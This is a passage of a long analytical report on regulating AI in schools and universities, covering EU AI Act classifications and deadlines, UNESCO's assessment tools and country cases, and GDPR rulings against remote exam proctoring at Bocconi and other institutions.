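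The Commission's limit is also open to a legal objection. The Commission bases it on the words "evaluate learning outcomes", but the same point in Annex III also covers cases in which the outcomes are used to steer a person's learning, as adaptive software does when it sets a pupil easier exercises after a poor result. In the Commission's favour, lawmakers put education on the list because such systems can shape the course of a person's life, and one easier exercise hardly does that. The Commission's reading is practical, but it fits the text poorly, and a court could reject it.

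An exam-monitoring system is high-risk only if it both monitors students and detects forbidden behaviour during a supervised test. The European Commission excludes plagiarism checks on homework and essays because students do this work unsupervised and the check comes after submission. The same reasoning seems to exclude software that looks for AI-written text in homework. These exclusions fit the Act's words, "during tests", but a plagiarism finding in a thesis can end a degree just as cheating in an exam can. Students accused based on a homework check do not get the protection of Articles 26, 27 and 86.

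### How a school can become a provider

Under Article 25, a school can take on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The last case is the most likely. For example, a college might subscribe to a general chatbot for drafting letters and then instruct its examiners to mark final essays with it. The college may then have to meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 for a model that it did not build and cannot inspect.

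A supplier's marketing affects how duties are divided between it and the college. The European Commission considers a general-purpose system high-risk from the start if its supplier presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows teachers grading exams with the product. In that case the supplier is the provider of a high-risk system and the college is only its deployer.

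The amended Article 25 normally obliges the original provider to help the new one with documentation, known faults and technical access. A supplier owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, so a college that did so anyway would be in a weak position. Staff rules that ban marking with general chatbots would spare a school this risk at no cost.

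### The exemption and its exception for profiling

Some systems fall within one of the four uses but play only a small part in the decision. Article 6(3) lets the provider exempt such a system from the high-risk category if it does one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by the year group applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has completed, such as checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous questions.
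- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as an examiner who has suddenly become much stricter, without replacing the human judgement.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating the documents in an application.

A provider that judges its own system not to be high-risk writes down its reasons and registers the system in the EU database. Neither the provider nor the school then has the duties that apply to high-risk systems. Authorities can ask for the written reasons, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

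The European Commission encourages buyers to check the database for such exemptions. But the 2026 amendment removed the short summary of the provider's grounds from the public entry, so a school will see which condition the provider relied on but not the reasons. The school should ask the supplier for the full assessment.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling, a term from the GDPR, is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age counts only if the system also draws conclusions about them. In the draft, the European Commission says that educational systems will often profile people, and that those that do are always high-risk. It counts even a municipality's software that assigns children to schools by address, siblings and available places as profiling.

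The Commission is much more lenient in another example. During an online test, a human proctor suspects a student of cheating because the student keeps looking away from the screen or types in an odd rhythm. The proctor checks this suspicion with an AI system trained on known cases of cheating. The system analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and flags the behaviour as consistent with cheating. The Commission exempts this system on the ground that it improves the result of a completed human activity.

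This seems to be wrong on the Commission's own definition of profiling. The processing is automated, the keystrokes are personal data, and the purpose is to evaluate how the student behaved. The only available defence, that the software assesses a single incident and not the student's character, seems to fail because the GDPR's definition expressly includes analysing a person's behaviour, which the software does when it infers cheating from typing patterns. If sorting children by address and siblings is profiling, this seems to be profiling too.

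The condition also fits the proctoring tool poorly. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission requires a completed activity that has led to a result, and the AI must not produce a materially different one. A suspicion is hardly a result, and a tool that can "deny" it can reverse it. The proctor may start a formal investigation after reading the report, so the output can affect the student's rights.

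If the example survives in the final guidelines, a cheating detector that flags candidates by itself would be high-risk, but the same detector would be exempt if it waited for a proctor to click a button, even though the student would face the same analysis. A university would be unwise to rely on the example, because the Court of Justice could disregard it.

The exemption for software that reviews teachers' marking has a similar weakness. Under the draft, a tool that compares recruiters' past decisions while evaluating their personal characteristics does not qualify for the exemption, because this amounts to profiling the recruiters. Software that tracks each teacher's marks over time and flags departures from the usual pattern comes close to profiling teachers in the same way. However, the Act's recitals list checking for anomalies in a teacher's grading pattern as an example of an exempt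 use, so the Commission has a stronger basis for the exemption here, at least while the school uses the results to check the marks and not to appraise the teacher.

### The ban on emotion recognition

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers both selling and using such systems for this purpose, so it binds suppliers and schools. It has applied since 2 February 2025.

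In separate guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission says that a university may use eye-tracking software in an online exam to see where a student is looking, for example to notice forbidden notes, because the software does not infer an emotion. A school may not use software that infers from pupils' faces or movements whether they are attentive. Both tools can use the same camera, but software may report that a student looked left for twenty seconds and may not infer that she has lost interest.

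Schools can apply the distinction because it depends on what the software reports, which they can see on the screen. The distinction also means that the ban covers attention, which many people would not call an emotion. The permitted eye tracking is still regulated, because monitoring an exam for cheating is one of the four high-risk uses.

The ban is also limited by the Act's definition of emotion recognition, which covers only systems that use biometric data, meaning data from a person's body or way of moving. In its draft on high-risk systems, the European Commission counts facial expressions, posture and typing rhythm as biometric, but not the typed text. A program that guesses a pupil's mood from her typing speed is therefore illegal in a school, while one that guesses it from the wording of her messages probably is not. Systems exempt from the ban because they serve a medical or safety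 purpose are usually classed as high-risk.

### When the duties apply

The EU brings the Act into effect in stages.

| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, including emotion recognition in education; the original duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on penalties, national authorities and general-purpose AI models |
| 27 July 2026 | The 2026 amendment, including the weaker literacy duty |
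| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent or of children |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the four uses in education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

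The high-risk duties for the four uses in education were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The law postponing them took effect on 27 July, six days before that date. The European Parliament's procedure file, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), dates its vote to 16 June, with 423 members in favour, 57 against and 174 abstaining. The published law dates the Council's decision to 29 June and the signing to 8 July. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the adoption date, which must be a mistake because the Parliament had not yet voted.

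Lawmakers gave missing standards as a main reason. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that turns a phrase such as "appropriate accuracy" into tests and procedures, and a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research, the bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025. They published one standard, on providers' quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Many member states were also late in setting up their national authorities.

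The reason for the delay is fair for suppliers, who would have had to prove compliance without an agreed way of measuring it. It is weaker for schools, which do not need a technical standard to keep logs, train the person in charge or tell pupils that software helps to mark their work. Lawmakers postponed these duties with the rest. The sixteen-month delay covers the whole 2026–27 school year, including final exams.

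Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that a provider first sold before the starting date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union applies this rule to the type and model, so a company that sells one copy of its exam-monitoring software in November 2027 can keep selling the unchanged version without meeting the new requirements. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A state school will usually benefit from this deadline, but a private school might use an old system indefinitely without any high-risk duties. Software that never changes is rare, though, and a buyer can require compliance in the contract.

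Until December 2027 a school mainly has to obey the GDPR, the bans and the milder literacy duty. Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but it depends on the high-risk category, so a rejected applicant probably cannot use it yet. Each member state also decides how far authorities can fine public bodies under the Act, so a state school may face a penalty in one country but not in another.

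### The Commission's guidelines for educators

Teachers are more likely to read the non-binding guidelines on AI for educators that the Commission published in March 2026. The guidelines are built around five considerations and contain separate questions for teachers and for schools to work through before and during the use of a tool. A "no" answer is meant to prompt a discussion and does not block the tool. The guidelines resemble ALTAI in this respect, but a teacher can answer their questions without knowing how the supplier trained the model.

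The method suits the many tools that the Act barely regulates, such as tutoring apps and homework checkers. Staff who find that none of them can explain a tool's feedback have learned something useful, even though no rule forces them to act. But a school can answer "no" to every question and keep using the tool. The questions become duties only if the school decides which answers rule a tool out.

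The guidelines give 2 August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, which was correct in March but is now out of date. They also describe tracking pupils' progress as high-risk, whereas the May draft excludes learning analytics from that category unless the results feed into grades. Neither document is binding, and the wording of Annex III gives some support to the guidelines' stricter view. A school can reasonably follow the May draft for now if its software only helps teachers see which pupils are falling behind. If teachers also consult those reports when they set final grades, the school should prepare for the high-risk duties.

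## How UNESCO's Recommendation reaches schools

UNESCO's Recommendation usually reaches schools through the ministry, which turns its paragraphs into laws, curricula or rules for buying software. Since 2021 UNESCO has written two tools to help ministries do this. It has also written guidance that teachers can use without waiting for their ministry.

### What governments agreed to do about education

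The Recommendation gives education and research their own policy area, paragraphs 101 to 111. A few paragraphs on health and well-being also matter to schools because they deal with children and chatbots.

| Subject | Paragraph | What governments should do |
|---|---|---|
| AI skills | 101, 102 | Offer AI literacy education at all levels, and teach the skills it depends on, from reading and numeracy to coding and critical thinking |
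| Ethics of AI | 106 | Develop curricula for every level, with online materials in local and indigenous languages |
| Teachers | 104 | Encourage research on AI in teaching and teacher training, and ensure that AI empowers teachers |
| Learners' thinking | 104 | Have AI support learning without reducing cognitive abilities |
| Monitoring and prediction | 104 | Set strict requirements for systems that monitor learners, assess their abilities or predict their behaviour |
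| Learners' data | 104 | Prevent misuse of the data that learners produce when they use an AI system |
| Chatbots for children | 125, 127, 128 | Write guidelines on them, let users refuse to deal with a machine, and study what happens when children treat one as a person |

Most of the Recommendation's protections for pupils are in paragraph 104, though its wording is uneven. Member states agreed on "strict requirements" for monitoring and prediction but did not specify any. EU lawmakers later devoted a chapter of the AI Act to such requirements.

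The clause on cognitive abilities is easy to agree with but hard to check. Pupils who use calculators probably get worse at long division, and most schools accept that. To apply the clause, a ministry would have to choose an ability, such as writing an argument unaided, test it before and after the software is introduced, and compare the results with those of pupils who did not use the software. Under paragraph 104, governments should have the impact of AI on students and teachers assessed, but the paragraph does not specify which abilities to test or how.

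The member states mostly used "should" in the Recommendation, but on data they used "must", ruling out "misuse, misappropriation or criminal exploitation, including for commercial purposes". This bans misuse for commercial purposes, not all commercial use. A supplier that uses pupils' answers to improve its product with the school's agreement can argue that this is not misuse, so a ministry that wants to ban commercial use has to write that rule itself.

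Teacher training gets the least attention. Paragraph 104 mentions it only as a subject on which governments should encourage research, and the policy area contains no direct request for ministries to train their teachers to use AI. The general promise of AI literacy in paragraph 101 would include teachers only as members of the public.

### The Readiness Assessment Methodology

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), launched in Prague in December 2022, is a questionnaire about a whole country. More than 20 experts helped write it. (UNESCO calls them a High-Level Expert Group, but they are separate from the EU group of the same name.) The questions cover five dimensions: law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. Many answers are figures from public databases. Others are written accounts of a law or policy, with a link to the text.

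UNESCO leaves room for local variation, but a typical assessment runs as follows:

1. A country asks for an assessment, or UNESCO's offices propose one.
2. UNESCO seeks the backing of senior politicians and sets up a national team from ministries, universities, civil society and companies. The education ministry is one of those it suggests.
3. A local consultant or research organisation coordinates the team.
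4. UNESCO trains the team at a launch event, and they agree on a plan.
5. The team fills in the questionnaire, with a workshop halfway through to deal with missing data.
6. The team presents a draft report to a wider group for comment.
7. UNESCO publishes the report with a roadmap, which sets out the institutions the country should build or strengthen.

A country can repeat the exercise later to measure its progress. UNESCO does not rank countries against each other.

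For the education questions, the team first reports whether the country has a law or policy on bringing AI or other digital tools into education, and whether anyone has evaluated it. It then answers the same two questions about training educators to teach the ethics of technology. It also reports the share of schools that have computers and internet access for teaching, the number of science graduates and doctorates in AI, and whether primary, secondary, vocational and university students learn about both the technical and the ethical side of AI.

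The education questions mostly measure whether a country can produce people who understand AI. None of them concerns pupils' data, exam monitoring or the effect of software on pupils' thinking, although paragraph 104 covers all three. The legal dimension includes data protection, but for the population in general. A country could therefore answer every education question well even if a tutoring company there trained its products on pupils' homework.

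### The Ethical Impact Assessment

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) covers one AI system at a time. Developers can use it, but UNESCO designed it mainly for officials who buy AI for public bodies. For example, a city's education department could use it when deciding whether to buy the mathematics tutoring app described earlier for all its schools.

Before it looks for a supplier, the department answers the scoping questions. It describes the app and its aim, and says whether pupils can opt out, challenge a result or have it reversed. It explains whether it considered ways to reach the same goal without AI, and why it prefers the app. It also has to consider whether anyone could adapt the app for social scoring or mass surveillance. Then it names who will make the final decision and plans whom to consult. One of UNESCO's prompts is to identify who has the least power to influence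 the tool, which in a school usually means the pupils. If children take part, the department needs to obtain consent carefully and use language they understand.

While choosing a supplier, the department works through seven groups of questions based on UNESCO's principles. The questions include whether the supplier has tested the app with different groups of pupils, whether the app's accuracy differed between them, and how anyone would notice if someone corrupted the training data. For each possible harm, the department rates how serious, widespread, likely and repairable it is. It also lists the events that would make it stop using the app immediately.

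After the launch, the department returns to the document at regular intervals, because the answers may change.

Schools find ALTAI hard to use because only the supplier knows many of the answers. UNESCO suggests putting those questions into the tender, which solves this problem because bidders have to answer them and the buyer can compare the replies. A company has a much stronger reason to be forthcoming before the contract is signed than afterwards. The department can also copy the answers into the contract, which binds the supplier to them.

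UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment has no pass mark, and UNESCO only encourages public bodies to publish it. Buyers also decide how much detail to give. The tool suits a city better than a single primary school that buys thirty licences online without a tender. It does not cover a teacher who signs her class up for a free app, because that involves no procurement.

### How many countries have completed an assessment

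There is no firm count of finished readiness assessments, because the published totals include those in progress. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* by ITU (2025), the UN telecommunications agency, puts the number of countries UNESCO had worked with at nearly 60. By November 2025, UNESCO (2025) was telling a UN commission that over 70 countries were carrying out the assessment. Some of them had hardly started, and others have joined since. Kazakhstan launched its assessment in May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment initiative*.

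At least nine countries had results from AI readiness assessments by late 2026. UNESCO quoted findings from Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa in its submission to the commission. Reports also exist for Bangladesh (UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025)), India (CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact*), Cambodia and Egypt. The full number is probably much higher, but the figure of 70 is not a count of completed assessments.

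UNESCO's assessments can also be confused with those run by the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which do not belong in UNESCO's total. UNDP completed 26 between 2024 and 2026, according to its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026).

UNESCO's assessments rely largely on money from outside donors, including the Japanese government and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity. The European Commission pays for a project to pilot both tools in 18 countries, so the EU is helping to spread UNESCO's principles as well as its own.

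### Chile

Chile was the first country to complete the assessment, according to *RAM Methodology*, an article by Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial, a project that compares AI in Latin American countries. Foresight, a Chilean consulting firm, worked with the science ministry to carry it out for UNESCO in under a year. A commission from several ministries answered the questionnaire, and workshops across the country drew about 300 people. The resulting report, UNESCO's *Chile* (2023), is 57 pages long.

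The government then updated its national AI policy through a decree dated 11 April 2024. The decree became official the following January, when the state gazette published it as *Aprueba actualización de la "Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial"* (Diario Oficial, 2025). According to the Índice article, the update incorporated all of the assessment's recommendations. The Chilean weekly Semanario Local reported that it goes further than the first version on governance and ethics, and that its themes include developing new talent and training the public. In May 2024 the government also sent Congress a bill that sorts AI systems by risk. The science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, said the bill drew on the assessment's findings.

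UNESCO recommended stronger laws on data protection and cybersecurity, supervised trials of new products, AI strategies for individual municipalities, retraining for workers and a working group on culture. The Índice article also lists a specialised body to oversee AI policy. None of these measures is specifically for schools, although a better data protection law would also cover pupils, and a municipality could include its schools in its strategy. The policy's theme of training the public is the most direct link to the classroom, but only a loose one.

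Chile's plans for AI in schools also predate UNESCO's assessment, so the assessment cannot have caused them. President Sebastián Piñera ordered a national AI strategy in August 2019, according to *Consulta Pública de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), a report by the science ministry, MinCiencia. That was more than two years before UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation. The action plan for the first policy included a revision of the school curriculum, as well as a website of free AI materials for schools and events for children, both due to start in 2022, according to MinCiencia.

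Other work on AI in Chilean schools also began domestically. For example, the education office of Cachapoal province won public money for a project on AI and digital citizenship in the new curriculum. The fund's rules tie its projects to the national plan for reviving education, which prioritizes learning, attendance, and mental health and life at school.

Etcheverry called UNESCO's recommendations "invaluable" in focusing the update, particularly on ethics, transparency and social effects. Her claim is plausible, and she was in a position to know, but the account of Chile's success comes from the minister, UNESCO's regional coordinator and Foresight's co-founder, who all had a stake in the project. The update also took place at the same time as the assessment, so some of the same changes might have happened without the assessment. The bill's risk categories look more like those in the EU's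 AI Act than anything in the Recommendation, which has no risk categories.

What happened in classrooms is even harder to establish. *IA en los PME* (2026), a Chilean policy brief from Universidad del Desarrollo on AI in schools' improvement plans, describes Latin American research on AI in education as being in its early stages, especially at school level.

### Guidance for teachers and pupils

UNESCO's education staff have also produced documents that deal much more directly with classroom use. The best known is the guidance on generative AI of September 2023. In it, UNESCO advised governments to set a minimum age of 13 for children who talk to chatbots on their own, and noted that many commentators consider this too young. It also advised governments to train teachers and to protect users' data, starting with a general data protection law where none exists. It advised schools and universities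 to check that a tool is ethically and educationally suitable before they adopt it.

UNESCO's age limit for independent conversations with chatbots is the demand in its work that a school could most easily check. It sets a specific age, and a teacher can recognise when it applies. For example, ten-year-olds discussing a chatbot's answer with their teacher are not having an independent conversation. But nobody is required to act on the limit, because UNESCO addressed it to governments, and until a government adopts it, a school that ignores it breaks no rule. Norway and New York have since introduced age-based restrictions of their own.

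In 2024 UNESCO published two competency frameworks, which fill much of the gap that paragraph 104 left on training:

- The student framework has 12 competencies in four areas: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and the design of AI systems. Students progress from understanding to applying to creating.
- The teacher framework has 15 competencies in five areas. The first two are the same, and the others are the foundations of AI, teaching with AI, and using AI for one's own professional development. Its levels are acquire, deepen and create.

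A ministry can compare its curriculum with the student framework line by line to see what is missing. The phrase "adequate AI literacy education" is too vague for that. The frameworks require little of individual schools, because most schools do not write the curriculum or run the teacher training colleges. They also set no deadline, and a competency such as a human-centred mindset is difficult to assess. A ministry would have to decide what a fifteen-year-old with that mindset can do that one without it cannot.

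In 2025 UNESCO published a report on protecting learners' rights when schools use AI, which starts from the human right to education. This approach has a practical advantage over the Recommendation because most countries have ratified treaties protecting that right. A parent may therefore be able to connect a complaint about AI to a duty the state has already accepted.

### How many institutions have a policy

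In May 2023, UNESCO surveyed more than 450 schools and universities and found that fewer than 10% had a policy or formal guidance on generative AI. In 2025, it published a survey of about 400 people in higher education in some 90 countries. Of these, 19% said their institution had a formal AI policy, and another 42% said guidance was under development.

The 61% figure includes institutions that were still working on their guidance, some of which may never finish it, so the fairer comparison is between under 10% and 19%. Even that comparison mixes two populations, because the earlier survey included schools and the later one did not. Both samples came from networks of institutions and academics that already work with UNESCO and are probably more interested in the subject than most. Among ordinary schools, the share with a written policy in 2023 may have been even lower than the earlier survey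 found.

A global average also hides large differences within regions. UNESCO found significant gaps between private and public universities in Latin America and called for more investment and stronger governance, according to Times Higher Education's *Latin America must address 'uneven' AI adoption across region* (2026).

Counting policies does not show what is in them. A one-paragraph ban on ChatGPT counts the same as a document that names the person responsible for pupils' data, but only the second would meet the definition of an operational requirement.

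### Whether it matters that nobody can enforce it

*Toward a draft text of a recommendation* explains that UNESCO invites states to apply the Recommendation and to report periodically on what they have done. When member states adopted the text in 2021, journalists asked about the lack of enforcement. UNESCO officials did not really answer the question. They replied that governments realised the world "needs" the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction, according to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021).

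In most countries, the alternative to UNESCO's Recommendation is no AI rules at all. *Governance Gaps* (2025), from the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, finds that virtually every country outside the United States, Europe and China lags behind in regulating AI. A ministry in such a country can have UNESCO's assessment done at little cost to itself if a donor pays.

When Cambodia went through UNESCO's readiness assessment, it had no final national AI strategy and was still drafting its data protection law, according to OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026). UNESCO therefore reached a country with almost no rules in place. But because work on the data protection law had already begun, its adoption would not show that the assessment had worked.

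The country assessments also suggest that the Recommendation can be useful without being enforceable in court. In South Africa, only 15% of people had basic computer skills, against a global average of about 44%. In Kenya, 17% of the rural population had an internet connection, compared with 44% in towns. In Senegal, women made up fewer than 30% of students in science and technology, and AI tools trained on data from French-speaking cities worked badly in the countryside and in local languages. Court enforcement would not supply computers to Kenyan village schools. For a ministry facing such gaps, a list of what is missing, with outside money attached, may be more useful than a right to sue.

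Governments help to write these reports, which weakens them as evidence of compliance. Unflattering findings, such as the figures from Kenya and South Africa, are more believable than descriptions of policies that a minister has just launched. Publication is also not guaranteed. Egypt built recommendations from its assessment into its national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030, but the assessment was not yet public when the government announced it, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report*. Until such a report is published, teachers and journalists cannot compare UNESCO's advice with the government's actions.

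The objection is strongest where a school or supplier profits from ignoring the principles. A ministry that wants better AI teaching and lacks a plan will use the competency frameworks without the threat of penalties. A company that makes money from pupils' data will not stop unless a national law forces it to, as UNESCO's advice that Chile strengthen its data protection law implies.

Governments can at least set themselves deadlines. Latin American and Caribbean states followed the Santiago Declaration of 2023 with another in Montevideo in 2024. In Santo Domingo, they agreed on priorities for 2026 and 2027, according to UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026). Parents and teachers' unions in the region can ask their ministries at the end of 2027 which of those priorities they have met.

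## Privacy: exam monitoring at Bocconi and the Free University of Amsterdam

Data protection authorities can fine a university for breaching the GDPR, but no one can fine it for ignoring UNESCO's principles or the HLEG Guidelines. Several of these authorities have ruled on exam monitoring since the pandemic moved exams online in 2020. The Dutch human rights institute has also ruled on a complaint from a student whose face the monitoring software sometimes failed to detect.

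### How remote monitoring works

Remote proctoring means supervising candidates through their own computers. In the simplest version a person watches them live by webcam and may ask them to film the room. Other products record the exam for a later check, or use AI to look for signs of cheating. Giannopoulou, Ducato and colleagues, in *From data subjects to data suspects*, a legal study of the European decisions, point out that many products combine these features. An automated exam typically runs like this:

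| Step | What happens | Data it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The student shows her face and identity card to the webcam | Photo, copy of the card |
| Lockdown | The software blocks other web pages and copy-and-paste | Log of activity on the computer |
| Monitoring | The webcam and microphone record, and an algorithm follows the face, eyes, voice or typing | Video, audio, keystrokes |
| Flagging | The algorithm marks anything unusual, such as a second person in the room | Flags, sometimes a score |
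| Review | A lecturer or trained proctor looks at the flags and decides | The decision, plus the recording for as long as the university keeps it |

Face detection checks whether there is a face in the picture, and a student it misses may not get into the exam. Face verification compares the face with a stored photo to confirm who the person is. The GDPR gives much stricter protection to data that confirm a person's identity, so a large part of the legal argument is about which of the two a product performs.

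The review at the end is the main safeguard, because a flag is only a guess. In the case it examined, the Portuguese authority doubted that this review was a genuine human decision. The university had given its lecturers no instructions, and they did not know what the algorithm treated as suspicious, so they had little basis for disagreeing with its flags.

### Bocconi's software

Bocconi, a private university in Milan, used software from the American company Respondus for its remote exams. After a student complained, the Italian data protection authority decided the case on 16 September 2021, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines.

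*The Italian Data Protection Authority fines Italian university Bocconi for unlawful processing*, by the law firm Portolano Cavallo, describes the software's two parts. LockDown Browser restricted what students could do on their computers, photographed them at the start and recorded their identity documents. Respondus Monitor analysed the video, including whether the face changed or disappeared, along with the keys pressed, the answer to each question and the time taken. After the exam, the software turned these data into flags and a "review priority", and the professor then judged whether the student had cheated.

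Bocconi argued that the monitoring gave guarantees similar to those of an ordinary exam. But an invigilator does not produce a file on how each candidate behaved. The authority accepted that Bocconi had to prevent cheating, but objected that the behavioural information the software generated was not strictly necessary for a valid exam. It also objected to the initial five-year storage period, and still found the period excessive after Bocconi cut it to one year during the case.

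### Why consent did not count

Bocconi had asked students to consent to the processing of their facial data. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if the person gives it freely. Students who refused could sit the exam in person, under arrangements to be agreed with the professor. The authority held that this alternative put students' health at risk during a pandemic and could make them fear negative consequences, so their consent was not free.

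One can feel some sympathy for Bocconi, since it did offer an alternative, but that alternative placed too much of a burden on the student. A seat in an exam hall on the same day, booked through an office rather than the person who marks the paper, would have been better. Even that might not have been enough, because the authority had a second reason. Issuing degrees is a task in the public interest, for private universities as well as public ones, and processing personal data for such a task needs a basis in law, which a student's signed consent cannot supply.

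Two years earlier, the Swedish authority had refused to accept consent from pupils. In late 2018, Anderstorp upper secondary school, in the municipality of Skellefteå, tested facial recognition for taking attendance. The trial covered 22 students over three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Facial Recognition Technology Creates a Fine Mess in Sweden*. The school board said that taking attendance took ten minutes per class and hoped to save 17,280 hours a year, according to *How to interpret Sweden's first GDPR fine on facial recognition in school*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

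The school had obtained consent from the students and their parents, but the authority held that it was not freely given because of a "significant imbalance" between the students and the school district, according to Hunton's *Swedish Data Protection Authority Issues First Fine Under GDPR*. The authority also found that the school had collected more data than it needed to take attendance. It fined the municipality 200,000 kronor (about €20,000), according to the Swedish DPA's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019). The maximum for a Swedish public authority was 10 million kronor. The breaches included Articles 35 and 36 of the GDPR, which require an impact assessment and, if the remaining risk is high, consultation with the authority before the processing starts. A trial with one class therefore needs the same preparation as a permanent system.

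Institutions have continued to make the same mistake. On 29 January 2026, the Italian data protection authority fined eCampus, an online university that used facial recognition to check attendance and presented consent to it as compulsory (Garante Privacy, 2026). The fine was €50,000, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Università Telematica e-Campus*. eCampus kept the system partly in use during the investigation, made some corrections that did not satisfy the authority, and finally switched it off. The authority took this and the university's cooperation into account when setting the fine, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor sanctions eCampus on facial recognition in online training* (2026).

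### The impact assessment, the transfers and the fine

The authority found Bocconi's data protection impact assessment inadequate. According to Giannopoulou and colleagues, the assessment did not properly consider whether the monitoring was necessary and proportionate. That would have meant comparing the monitoring with other ways of examining students, such as an oral exam or questions that are hard to answer by copying.

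Some educators were using such alternatives. The same authors surveyed educators at 38 universities in Britain, Italy and the Netherlands in 2021 and received 194 responses. About 13% of respondents had used remote proctoring, and many others had held online exams without it. The authors warn against generalising from these results, but they at least show that remote exams were possible without monitoring software.

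A Danish decision gives an idea of a sound assessment. A university used recorded monitoring for a single exam, in which every question had one correct answer and students did not have to explain how they reached it, so outside help would have been hard to spot in the answers. The university chose the least intrusive program and kept the recordings for 21 days. The Danish authority accepted this but told the university to explain more clearly that the software recorded browsing and could capture sensitive information.

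Bocconi also sent the data to Respondus in the United States under standard contractual clauses, in which the foreign recipient promises to protect the data to European standards. The contract did not describe Respondus's security measures in enough detail for students to rely on them, and the university's privacy notice was vague about the transfer.

The notice also contained links that led to the wrong page, used open-ended phrases such as "by way of example", and did not explain how the flags worked. Bocconi had informed the students' representatives, but the authority held that the university had to inform every student.

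The authority fined Bocconi €200,000 and banned it from further processing students' biometric data, from profiling them and from sending such data to the United States. The bans probably mattered more than the fine, since they ended the use of the monitoring functions. The fine may have been reduced later. Constructor's *How to Run Exam Monitoring in Italy Without Getting Fined* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells proctoring software, gives the amount as €150,000 after court proceedings, while Enforcement Tracker lists the original amount.

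An institution that hires a contractor to monitor exams remains responsible for data protection. Every decision in the study by Giannopoulou and colleagues treats the university as the controller, though the Portuguese authority added that a supplier also becomes a controller for data it uses for its own purposes, such as improving its product. The EU's recruitment office, EPSO, used an outside company to monitor its tests in 2023, and EPSO itself received a reprimand in November 2024 after three complaints, according to a summary by the EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU institutions.

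### Whether exam software processes biometric data

The most contested part of the Bocconi decision concerns biometric data. The GDPR defines these as data from specific technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics which "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. Bocconi's software did not compare students' faces with a database or identify students automatically.

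The Italian authority nevertheless found that the software processed biometric data. The software analysed the student's face to confirm that she was present throughout and that nobody had taken her place. Respondus had stated that the software created a biometric template, a digital representation of the face, though it did not use the template directly to identify anyone.

The objection is that a program can detect that a face has disappeared without identifying whose face it was. An Amsterdam judge ruling on similar software found that the flagging involved no biometric data. The Portuguese authority avoided the question but found the processing disproportionate. The Italian reading seems right for software that checks whether the same person is still sitting there, because that confirms identity, but it is a stretch for software that only counts faces.

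Italy's highest court has since interpreted biometric data broadly. In *Ordinanza n. 12967 del 13/05/2024* (2024), the Corte di Cassazione held that software that automatically analyses exam video processes biometric data if the result allows or confirms identification, even if a person makes the final check. The official summary does not name the university, but the facts fit Bocconi.

The biometric label has large consequences because processing biometric data in the public interest needs a specific provision in law, and Italy had none for exams. A better privacy notice or a shorter storage period would not have made the processing lawful. Bocconi could only switch the function off or wait for lawmakers. That is a harsh result for a university that had weeks to organise its exams, though the five-year storage period had nothing to do with the emergency.

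The authority has since given universities guidance that is easier to follow. They may record video and audio of an exam, including the candidate's face, if they extract no biometric data and set a suitable storage period, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy guarantor*. They may not use typing or internet activity to produce risk scores or warning signals, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Questions and Answers*. A university can check whether it complies by looking at which functions it has turned on.

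Bocconi still uses LockDown Browser for written exams that students take in the classroom on their own devices. According to the exam privacy notice of Bocconi University (2025), staff check identity cards in person, and the data listed for these exams are names, student numbers and identity documents. Under the Italian version of the notice (Bocconi University, 2025), the university may also check a student's traffic on the campus Wi-Fi, even after the exam, but only if it suspects misconduct, instead of monitoring everyone.

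### Robin Pocornie's complaint in Amsterdam

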